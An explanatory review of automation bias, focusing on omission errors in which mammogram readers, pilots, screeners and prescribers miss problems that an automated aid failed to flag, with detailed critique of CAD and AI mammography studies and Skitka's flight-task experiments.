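# Omission errors: why people miss what an automated aid does not flag, and why training has not fixed it

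## What are omission and commission errors?

Breast-screening programmes take X-ray images, called mammograms, of large numbers of women without symptoms. A reader, usually a radiologist, checks each woman's images and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Many readers have software that marks suspicious areas on the images. Suppose a mammogram shows a cancer that a careful reader could see, but the software doesn't mark it. The reader looks over the images, finds nothing that seems to need a second look, and passes the case as normal.

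An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. For example, someone reading a mammogram misses a cancer that the software did not mark, but would have caught it without the software. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong alert or wrong advice from the aid although better information was available, such as when the reader recalls a healthy woman for more tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. The aid can be any automated system that alerts a person to possible problems and leaves the decision to them, so the terms apply to cockpit warning displays as well as mammography software.

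### Where the terms come from

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the distinction in the 1990s while studying cockpit automation. Computers were taking over work such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. Airlines and regulators wanted fewer human errors, but the two researchers suspected that the new systems would also produce a new kind of error. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, defines a commission error as either acting on a warning without checking it or acting on it even though other instruments contradict it.

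Mosier and Skitka classify both kinds of error as automation bias. *Automation bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues first published in 1998, defines the term by the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the aid's output instead of searching and checking for themselves.

Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on mammography by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, applies it whenever a person makes more errors with an aid than without one. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes it as a tendency to over-rely on automated systems. The older definition is narrower and more useful because it includes a cause. A reader can do worse with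 an aid for other reasons. For instance, the aid may shift their decision threshold (how suspicious a finding must look before they act on it) while they search as hard as ever.

### How the software marks an image

The early mammography programs are called computer-aided detection, or CAD. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of them, the ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. It marked findings with asterisks and triangles, one symbol for each type (Worthy, 2010). A competitor, Second Look, printed the mammogram on paper with rectangles around clusters of tiny calcium specks and ellipses around possible masses.

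The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look describes how the program chose what to mark. It filtered the image to bring out small bright spots, compared each with its surroundings, and kept groups of more than three specks in which every speck lay within 3 millimetres of another. A separate filter picked out bright, roughly round regions that might be masses. The program then compared all the candidates in a case and marked those most likely to be malignant. On 930 mammograms that had led to a diagnosis of breast cancer, it marked the cancer in 791, or 85%, leaving 139 cancers without a correct mark. CAD programs also marked a great deal of healthy tissue. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which ImageChecker averaged about two marks per case.

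The manufacturers intended radiologists to consult CAD only after their own search. According to the approval notice for ImageChecker in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the marks are brought to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading. With Second Look, the radiologist first read the films as usual and decided whether the woman needed further tests, then checked the printout and looked again at the marked places. If there were no marks, the radiologist did not need to look again.

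Under that procedure, the aid's failure to mark a lesion ought to be harmless, since the reader finishes searching before seeing the marks. The FDA accepted this reasoning and concluded that Second Look, used as labelled, did not increase the potential for missed lesions. But the conclusion also assumes that people search just as hard when they know a second check is coming. The trial behind the approval was a poor test of that assumption. Ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms and recorded their decisions before and after they saw the marks, and the number of women they wanted to examine further rose from 657 to 677. The radiologists knew during every first reading that the printout would follow. They had asked for further tests somewhat less often in earlier months without the software (13.3% of cases, against 16.6% on the first pass in the trial), so there is no sign that they had become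 less willing to act. But a count of follow-up requests cannot show how many cancers they overlooked.

Current AI, which learns from large collections of example images, usually gives a score along with the mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one commercial product outlining suspicious areas and giving each a percentage for the suspicion of malignancy. Another, MammoScreen 4, scores each finding, each breast and the whole mammogram, according to the product description that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces.

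The timing of the marks has changed too. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) for iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection describes software for concurrent use, where the marks are available during the reading, and MammoScreen 4 works the same way. Readers who use such products as intended may never complete their own search before seeing the marks.

### Three forms of silence

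An aid can fail to flag a cancer in more than one way, and a reader may respond differently to each.

The plainest example is a blank case, in which no image has a mark. The software may still have found something but scored it too low to display. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI marked an area only if it scored at least 10 out of 100. A cancer that scored 9 would have been left unmarked, just like healthy tissue. How often an aid marks nothing therefore depends partly on the cut-off.

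The software may also mark only areas that contain no cancer. Alberdi and colleagues count this as a software failure, just like leaving the image unmarked, because the cancer itself carries no mark. The situation is different for the reader, because the wrong marks are a distraction. *The message matters*, a paper on how the wording of CAD advice affects cancer detection, cites earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers than they did without CAD, both when the software highlighted nothing and when the cancer lay outside the highlighted area.

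Misplaced marks also make experiments harder to score. A reader may recall a woman who has cancer because of a suspicious area that contains no cancer, and a study that counts only recalls will record a success. Alberdi and colleagues reviewed 5,839 written reports on 59 cancer cases from a British CAD trial to see which areas the readers had pointed to. About 13.5% of the recalls were based on the wrong area, and the pattern was the same with and without CAD.

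The display can also give an explicit all-clear by labelling the case normal or assigning it a reassuring category. In practice, there is no sharp line between this and a blank display. Intelerad's image viewer manual, *Displaying CAD Marks on Mammography Images*, describes a summary of findings that stays on the screen even when the software has detected no abnormality. Some programmes use AI for triage, sorting cases into groups by expected cancer prevalence before anyone reads them. Putting a woman in the low-risk group comes close to stating that she is healthy.

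Accepting a wrong "normal" from an aid has features of both kinds of error. It is a commission error by definition, because the reader has followed wrong advice, but the result is a missed cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment with explicit verdicts, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside a category on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale, that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and less experienced readers did much worse. This is strong evidence about wrong advice but weaker evidence about an absent mark, where the reader has no verdict to agree with.

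### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reader detects. Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader identifies as normal. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a real problem. For breast screening, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* puts prevalence below 1%, and Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard, in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), supposes it is about 0.4% in North America.

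The table shows how an imaginary reader with 80% sensitivity and about 90% specificity would perform on 1,000 ordinary screening cases, and then on 1,000 cases from an enriched test set, which contains far more disease than ordinary practice.

| | Ordinary screening | Enriched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers present (prevalence) | 5 (0.5%) | 500 (50%) |
| Cancers recalled | 4 | 400 |
| Cancers missed | 1 | 100 |
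| Normal cases left alone | 895 | 450 |
| Normal cases recalled | 100 | 50 |

The reader is equally good in both columns, but ordinary screening yields only one missed cancer to study. Cancers that the aid has also failed to mark are even rarer. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the aid marks 85% of cancers, fewer than one woman in 1,000 has an unmarked cancer, and a researcher would need to screen nearly 19,000 women to find 14 such cases. Taib and colleagues instead assembled a set of 60 mammograms, 40 of them with cancer, chosen so that the AI had missed 14 of the cancers.

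The FDA's guidance to manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), warns that enriching a test set will probably change how readers perform. Wolfe points out that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. The miss rate in an enriched set, where targets are more common than in a clinic, is therefore a bad guide to the clinical miss rate.

The FDA also advises manufacturers not to choose test cases by how the software performed on them. This makes sense for a company that wants to show that its product helps readers overall. Researchers who study omission errors do select cases this way, and they have little alternative, because they want to know what happens to the reader once the aid has failed. Their results therefore give the harm per silent failure. Estimating how many cancers are missed as a result per 1,000 women also requires knowing how often the aid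 fails.

### Showing that the aid caused the miss

People also miss cancers when they read films without software. The paper on variable-size prompts cites reviews of cancers found between screening rounds, in which 16% to 27% showed some abnormality on the earlier films. Readers had overlooked some of these abnormalities and noticed but dismissed others. When the software leaves a hard-to-detect cancer unmarked and the reader misses it, that reader may have missed it anyway.

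A miss can be attributed to the aid only if the same person, or a comparable one, would have caught the problem without it. For a set of cancers that the aid does not flag, the effect of the missing flags is the sensitivity of unaided readers on those cancers minus the sensitivity of aided readers on the same cancers. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers without CAD recalled 54% of the cancers that had no mark anywhere, and readers with CAD recalled 33%. Out of 100 such readings, the aided group would miss 67 and the unaided group 46, so only the difference of 21 can be attributed to the aid. This is a net figure, since a few readers may have done better with the software than without it.

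Comparing marked with unmarked cancers among readers who all have the aid exaggerates its harm, because the unmarked cancers are harder to find on average. In the British trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD tended to mark the cancers that readers would recall without it and to fail on the ones they would miss unaided. Readers would therefore find fewer of the unmarked cancers even if they never looked at the software's output.

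Researchers have made the proper comparison, between performance with and without an aid, in two ways. Taib and colleagues had the same ten readers go through the same cases twice, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that readers do not remember the cases. The fixed order is not ideal, although any memory of the cases should have helped the readers in the AI round. Alberdi and colleagues instead gave one set of cases to two equivalent groups of readers, one with an aid and one without. Skitka did much the same with 80 students in a simplified flight task. The critical test was six events for which the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed more of them than students without it.

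Commission errors cannot always be compared with the errors people make unaided. In Skitka's task, a commission error meant obeying a wrong instruction from the aid. Students without an aid had no instruction to obey, so she could report only how often the aided students made the error. In mammography the comparison is possible, because an unaided reader can recall a healthy woman over the same harmless shadow that the software would have marked. False recalls therefore need to be compared with unaided reading, just as missed cancers do.

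## Do people with an imperfect aid miss more than people with none?

An experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight task is the standard evidence that people with an imperfect aid can miss more than people with none. Skitka describes it as the first study in her report to NASA, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published it as a journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Before the experiment, the group had only assumed that automation makes people less watchful.

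### Six silent events in a hundred

Each student flew eight simulated flights, a little over eight minutes each, on a desktop computer with a four-panel screen. In one panel the student used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target. This task needed the most constant attention because it never stopped. A second panel showed a map on which the aircraft passed red and blue triangles, and the student had to press the button of the matching colour at each one. A third panel held the gauges. When a gauge moved into its red zone, the student had to press its button, or a reset button if three went red together. After ten seconds the gauge returned to normal by itself, so a student who looked away for too long lost the chance to respond.

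The fourth panel was for the aid. For half of the students, it displayed event alerts with the button to press. For the other half, it stayed empty, and they were not told about an aid.

The eight flights included 100 events, or one every 40 seconds on average. The aid gave a correct message for 88 of them, no message for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Before the flights, the experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

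Skitka counted a silent event as missed only if the student did nothing, because even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. Even under this lenient rule, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The unaided students caught nearly all of the events, so the events were easy to see.

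These averages amount to 41% of events missed with the aid and 3% without. The discussion in the NASA report instead gives the aided students' accuracy on the six events as 65%, which would mean they missed 35%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news story about the published article, has 41% and 3%, so the 65% looks like a slip. It may have come from the commission errors. The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six.

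In the 1999 study, students with a very reliable but imperfect aid did better over all 100 events than those without one, but worse on the events where the aid failed. The abstract's statement that participants without automation outperformed those with the aid is true only of those events.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives a correct message | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
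| Aid is silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka reports the totals, the scores on the 88 ordinary events and the average number of errors; the other figures follow by subtraction. The aided group averaged about 0.38 fewer correct responses than the unaided group on each event the aid failed to flag, and about 0.13 more on each event with a correct message. One failure to flag an event therefore cancelled the benefit of roughly three correct messages. The aided group still scored higher overall because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong.

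The aid's benefit is harder to interpret than its harm, because Skitka scored the two differently. On the 88 ordinary events, a student who saw the gauge go red but pressed the wrong button got no credit. A message naming the right button would therefore help students choose the button as well as notice the event. The stricter scoring probably helps explain why the unaided students got only 82% of the ordinary events right but 97% of the six silent ones.

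### Did the students overrate the aid?

In a questionnaire after the flights, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced about 81% of events. It had announced 94%, so they thought it failed about three times as often as it did. They underrated its instructions by a similar margin. These answers do not fit the explanation that the students stopped watching the gauges because they believed the aid was nearly perfect.

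The students gave these estimates at the end of the session, after seeing some of the failures, and may have trusted the aid more at the start. Their answers are also rough, since three of the 40 aided students said that the aid was 100% reliable and then, in the same questionnaire, estimated how often it had failed. Even so, the average student did not finish the session thinking that the aid could go unmonitored, and the instructions had said outright that it could not.

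Although the students as a group underrated the aid, trust still seems to have affected their errors, and the more trusting students probably missed more. In Skitka's table, the more often students thought the aid had failed, the fewer omission errors they made. The correlation was −0.35 for their estimates of the share of wrong instructions, which was statistically significant, and −0.32 for their estimates of the share of events the aid had failed to announce, which the table does not mark as significant. The text beside the table says the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to err, apparently because of a misreading of the minus signs.

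Two other beliefs were more strongly correlated with errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in errors associated with this belief, about 19% for omission errors and 44% for commission errors. Students who believed that the aid made their own responses more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (0.44 and 0.59).

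The questionnaire can't establish that handing over responsibility causes omission errors, because a student who had relied on the aid throughout would naturally agree afterwards that it had taken some of the responsibility. The correlations also come from only 39 students, so their true size is uncertain.

People can depend on an aid without thinking highly of it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe a proposal by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators may knowingly use an unreliable aid to save their attention for other work. Students in the flight task had good reason to do this because the joystick needed constant attention, but the results showed no sign that they did. Students with the aid did not steer significantly better, in the statistical sense, than those without the aid, and they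 rated the task as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high.

### Professional pilots

The students were earning course credit, and missing a gauge had no consequences for anyone. Pilots have years of training in checking their instruments, so one might expect them to do better.

In the 1998 study that supplied the definition of automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors, and Alberdi and colleagues report that the pilots made both. Professional experience evidently does not prevent omission errors.

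It is less clear how many of the pilots' misses the automation caused. Aviation Today calls the student experiment the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, so the earlier pilot study had no unaided group. The later experiment was designed to fill this gap, but its participants were students.

Aviation Today describes a commission error that pilots made in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, apparently part of the same research. The displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five other indicators besides the message on the crew alerting display. When a false fire message appeared, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without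 other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' memories may help explain the contradiction. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who recalls seeing other signs of fire can sincerely believe that he or she checked. Accounts of omission errors also call for care, because a person who says afterwards that the instruments looked normal may not have looked at them.

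Aviation Today mentions one comparison by other researchers, in which 25% of the pilots using traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed the condition automatically. The difference is large, but it measures how crews responded to automation, not what they fail to notice when the automation gives no warning.

### Baggage screening and prescribing

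Many studies of aided detection lack either an unaided group or an aid that sometimes misses a real problem. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, included an unaided group. They asked 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that could put a red frame around the whole bag or around the suspicious object, or display "No target".

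The aid was right 75% of the time and never failed to report that a bag contained a weapon. It sometimes raised an alarm over a harmless bag, or pointed to the wrong object in a bag that did contain a weapon. Students detected weapons more accurately with the aid than without it, but the screeners showed no measurable improvement. The screeners also followed the "No target" message more often than the students did. In this experiment that message was always correct, so following it was the right response and not an omission error.

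*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) came closer to answering this question. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees each prescribed for nine imaginary patients in a simulated system. Each patient came with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In one case, prescribing it could have been lethal. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference built into the system.

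For three patients, the system gave no alerts, and the students knew it. For another three, it gave an alert when the student entered the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug but gave a false one for a safe drug. The researchers assigned patients to these conditions at random, so differences in difficulty should even out. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

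Without alerts, the students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, but the rate rose to 78% when the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and falsely flagged another on the list. Neither longer lists nor interruptions changed this pattern. Even with only three drugs to check, students missed the dangerous one 79% of the time when the alert was on the wrong drug, compared with 46% without alerts.

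The rise from 49% to 78% cannot be attributed to silence alone, because a false alert accompanied it every time. The system produced exactly one alert for every patient, right or wrong, so a student who noticed this could reasonably have taken the alert as the answer and stopped looking. The result is therefore more relevant to a mammogram on which the software has marked a harmless shadow and left the cancer unmarked than to one with no marks at all.

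The instructions may also have widened the gap a little. When there were no alerts, the system advised students to use the reference to find errors, which could account for some of the extra care they took in those cases. Students who saw alerts had only the general warning to double-check.

Skitka's experiment avoids the problem of the accompanying false alert because its silent events were separate from its wrong instructions. In a later experiment with the same task, which also varied training and crew size, aided students missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events. That was somewhat fewer than the 2.44 in the original study, but still far more than the unaided students had missed there. The flight task is an imperfect guide to medicine, though, because its events were plain to anyone who glanced at the right panel, whereas the medical students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs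 even when they knew that nothing was checking for them. When people already miss many problems on their own, an aid's silence can cause fewer additional misses.

The prescribing figures also suggest that an aid can fail often and still reduce misses. Lyell and colleagues' alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. With good and bad alerts taken together, students missed the dangerous drug in 44% of cases, compared with 49% without alerts. But they also refused to prescribe a safe drug in 36% of cases, up from 7%.

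## What happened when mammogram readers used early computer-aided detection?

Between January 2001 and July 2002, 50 readers at five English screening centres tested the CAD program ImageChecker. Thirty were radiologists, 15 were radiographers trained to read mammograms and five were breast clinicians. The organisers wanted to know whether a radiographer with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each mammogram.

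Each reader examined the same 180 cases twice, once with the software's marks and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of the cancers and missed the other 20, which were diagnosed between screening rounds.

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, reported that CAD made no significant difference to either measure. They then ran a second study with 120 cases chosen to favour the software. Film readers had previously missed all 44 cancers in the set, and the researchers preferred cancers that CAD marked. Even so, the 35 readers' average sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with CAD, an increase just short of statistical significance.

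### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average in the main trial may have stayed flat because readers ignored the marks, or because CAD helped them with some cancers and hindered them with others. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues obtained the trial data and compared each reader's two decisions on the same cancer (*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, 2005). In 422 of 2,988 pairs of decisions, the reader recalled the woman once but not the other time.

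| | Recalled only with CAD | Recalled only without CAD | Net effect of CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cancers that CAD marked correctly | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| 15 cancers that CAD missed | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| All 60 cancers | 220 | 202 | +18 |

Readers often change their minds when they see a case again, so many of these changes would have happened without CAD. But if the software had no influence, the balance of changes should have been about the same whether or not it marked the cancer. Instead, readers did better with CAD when it marked the cancer and worse when it didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.03, or 0.045 in a test that compared whole cases instead of single decisions).

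Readers missed 14.0% of the cancers that CAD marked correctly when they read without it, and 12.4% when they read with it. For the cancers that CAD missed, their miss rate rose from 57.1% without CAD to 59.4% with it. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. The near-zero average combines a small gain on many cancers with a slightly larger loss on a few.

The gain could have been much bigger. The readers made 314 misses without CAD on cancers that the software could mark, and still made 279 with it. If they had acted on every mark on these cancers, and missed no more of the others, their overall miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. CAD marked well over half of the normal cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer, and readers often dismissed correct marks along with false ones.

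CAD had a clearer effect on readers when it marked nothing than when it marked something. When CAD left a normal case unmarked, readers recalled the woman 9.7% of the time, compared with 15.5% when they read the same films without CAD. This statistically significant reduction spared healthy women unnecessary tests. But a reader who is more willing to pass a case because it has no marks will also be more willing to pass one with a cancer that the software has missed.

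Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, looked for this loss in individual areas of the image. They studied the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall, in which an expert had identified 82 areas of cancer. With CAD, readers noted the correctly marked areas 1.6 percentage points more often than without it, and the other areas, nearly all of which had no mark, 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant. The same people read the same films both ways, so this is good evidence that a missing mark lowers detection, though it suggests that the effect in this trial was modest.

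### An experiment with twenty missed cancers

CAD left only three to six of the trial's cancer cases without any marks, too few to study how readers respond to unmarked cases. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's files. Thirty had cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of them, leaving nine unmarked and marking only healthy tissue in the other 11.

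The researchers wanted readers to use the marks just as they had in the trial, so they disguised the change. They included ten correctly marked cancers, close to the 11 to 13 in each of the trial's three sets, and only a few more cancers in total than the trial set with the most. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial then read the new cases with CAD. The instructions were again to look at the films in the normal way first and then at the marks.

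The researchers had not initially planned a comparison group, since they only wanted to estimate how often people make mistakes when CAD does. But the readers recalled 52% of the cancers, whereas readers using CAD in the trial had recalled 76%. Either the software's failures had misled these readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers gave the same films, without CAD, to 19 other readers.

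| Cases | Number | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancers, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% | −16 |
| Normal, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% | +6 |
| Normal, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% | +5 |

The cancers were hard to detect, since even the unaided readers missed a third. But the readers with CAD missed many more, and the gap was widest where the software had marked nothing. A conference abstract on the same experiment (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*) gives 46% and 88% for the unmarked cancers. This looks like a mistake, because in the full paper both numbers are the unaided group's scores, 46% on unmarked cancers and 88% on unmarked normal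 cases.

Some of the cancers may not have been visible. Six of the most experienced unaided readers looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. In several cases, at least two of them could not see the cancer even with a magnifying glass. The researchers concluded that six cancers, four of them unmarked, were probably undetectable on a mammogram, and repeated the analysis without them. On the remaining unmarked cancers, the gap shrank from 25 points to the 21 mentioned earlier (33% with CAD and 54% without). For the wrongly marked cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%.

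The published averages imply that the unaided readers recalled the six women with "invisible" cancers nearly half the time, but recalled only 14% of healthy women. Something on those films must have looked suspicious, whether or not it was the cancer. It is still sensible to leave these cases out, because a recall over harmless tissue does not count as detecting a cancer. But that leaves only five unmarked cancers, and the gap might have been rather different with a different set of five.

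### How much of the gap came from silence?

The researchers thought of the unaided group only after seeing the first results, so they could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. The CAD group had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with six of 19), which should not have put it at a disadvantage. But it also did worse on the cancers that the software marked correctly, and missing marks cannot explain that difference.

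If that 9-point gap reflects a difference between the groups that applies equally to all the cancers, then the lack of flags accounts for about 16 of the 25 points. Among the cancers that were probably visible, it accounts for about 12 of the 21 points.

Even this may overstate the effect of the missing marks. The correctly marked cancers were easy, so the two groups had little room to differ on them, and the same difference in caution could produce a wider gap on harder cancers. On the correctly marked cancers, unaided readers made nine recalls for every miss, while readers with CAD made about four. If the odds of recall differed by the same factor on the five visible unmarked cancers, the CAD group would have recalled about 36% of them even if the missing marks had no effect, which is close to the 33% it actually recalled.

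These corrections may go too far, however. The 9-point gap comes from only ten cancers and is not statistically significant, so it may be partly chance. CAD may also have caused some of it, if readers used to dismissing false marks dismissed correct ones too. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. The CAD group also recalled fewer healthy women, whether or not the images had marks, so its readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance could have come from the software or from the people in the group.

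The original trial is a better guide on this point because each reader served as their own comparison. Across all the cancers that CAD missed, whether it marked nothing or marked the wrong place, the gap between aided and unaided reading was about 2 points in the trial and about 18 in the later experiment. Some of this discrepancy is expected, since most of the cancers that CAD missed in the trial had marks elsewhere on the images, and the later experiment found a smaller loss on such cases. But a difference between the groups probably also contributed.

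The readers' earlier experience with CAD may also have widened the gap. In each of the trial's sets, only one or two of the unmarked cases had cancer, while six to 11 were normal. Readers could reasonably have learned that a blank printout usually meant no cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer, and nobody had told the readers that the software would be less reliable. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that these expectations may have influenced the results. The experiment may therefore show what happens when a familiar aid suddenly gets worse. Such an aid is likely to do more harm than one whose weaknesses people already know.

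Several readers did not notice that CAD was missing more cancers. Only ten of the 20 returned the questionnaire about the new cases, and four of those ten thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when it had missed two-thirds, up from about a third or less in the trial's sets. Eight thought the cases were as easy as the earlier ones or easier. Five found the marks more useful than before, because fewer of them seemed distracting. The students in Skitka's flight task, by contrast, overestimated how often their aid failed. They could see a gauge in its red zone, whereas a reader can tell that CAD has missed a cancer only by finding it.

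### Other evidence on unmarked cancers

A larger British study reached a more reassuring conclusion. Eight readers reread about 10,000 mammograms from 1996, noting any abnormalities before they looked at the CAD marks. In *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005) concluded that readers were "not adversely influenced" when CAD failed to mark an abnormality. As support, the fuller account in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that readers recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancers CAD had not marked correctly.

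Those 29 recalls show that a missing mark did not always stop a reader from recalling a patient. But the same readers never read the films without CAD, so the effect of the missing marks is unknown. It is also unclear how many of the 193 cancers were visible on the films. The original screening in 1996 found only five of them, and doctors diagnosed the rest afterwards, some more than three years later.

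In the study, readers recalled 21 of 85 women (25%) whose images had marks only in the wrong place, compared with eight of 108 (7%) whose images had no marks. The missing marks may not explain the whole difference, because CAD probably found more to mark on images that looked suspicious anyway.

A 2006 study by Taplin, Rutter and Lehman in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* compared readings with and without CAD. According to the medical news outlet Patient Care, CAD had no overall effect on cancer detection. But when the software failed to mark a visible lesion, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without CAD. This agrees with the lesion-by-lesion results from the British trial, which had different readers.

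### Stronger and weaker readers

CAD's effect may also depend on who is using it. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) returned to the British trial and scored each of the 50 readers on how well they told cancers from normal cases without CAD. The score was the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of normal cases they recalled, and it ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers also rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

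From these two measures, they estimated the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer with and without CAD. The estimates suggested that CAD helped most readers with the easier cancers and hindered the best readers with the harder ones. The researchers used this pattern to divide the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at the point where half of the readers missed them, and then checked the readers' actual decisions.

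CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) for the 44 readers below the line. It lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) for the six strong readers above the line. Without CAD, those six had recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the others, so the loss was larger than their 11-point advantage. In total, the 44 readers gained about 32 correct recalls on the easier cancers, and the six lost about 13 on the harder ones.

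CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. Povyakalo and colleagues separated the cancers by whether CAD had marked them correctly and found no significant effect on the strong readers' sensitivity in either category. In their model, the largest estimated harm to a strong reader was among the correctly marked cancers. These results do not show that the strong readers missed cancers because they trusted CAD when it left a cancer unmarked.

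The size of the loss is also doubtful. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where CAD seemed to help and hinder, which tends to exaggerate a difference. Only six people were in the stronger group. Readers chosen for an exceptional score on one reading will also tend to do a little worse on another, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to have mattered much, because readers' scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity.

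Alberdi and colleagues dealt with this problem more directly in their 2008 analysis of the same trial by ranking readers on their combined results with and without CAD. They still estimated a loss for the top 10% to 20% of readers on moderately difficult cancers. But that estimate was for areas that CAD had marked correctly, so the losses were not omission errors. They suggest that strong readers may find the marks distracting, or may become less suspicious of a doubtful area once CAD marks it, because so many of its marks are false.

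## Do radiologists miss more when present-day AI is silent?

In a study by Taib and colleagues, ten readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. All ten worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They used a commercial product from Lunit while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers ran the test in 2024 and 2025 and published the full results in *Radiology* in July 2026.

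The AI correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed the other 14. It also put false marks on the images of 14 of the 20 healthy women. The median reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers unaided, but only five or six with AI. AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.002 for the drop. With ten readers, the researchers' test can produce a value that low only if all ten change in the same direction, so every reader probably found fewer of these cancers with AI. The same people read the cases with and without AI, so the result can't be due to differences between groups of readers, which complicated the 2004 CAD experiment by Alberdi and colleagues.

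In some of the 14 cases, the AI may have marked an area other than the correct one. Taib describes them in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) as cases where the AI "failed to highlight the correct area".

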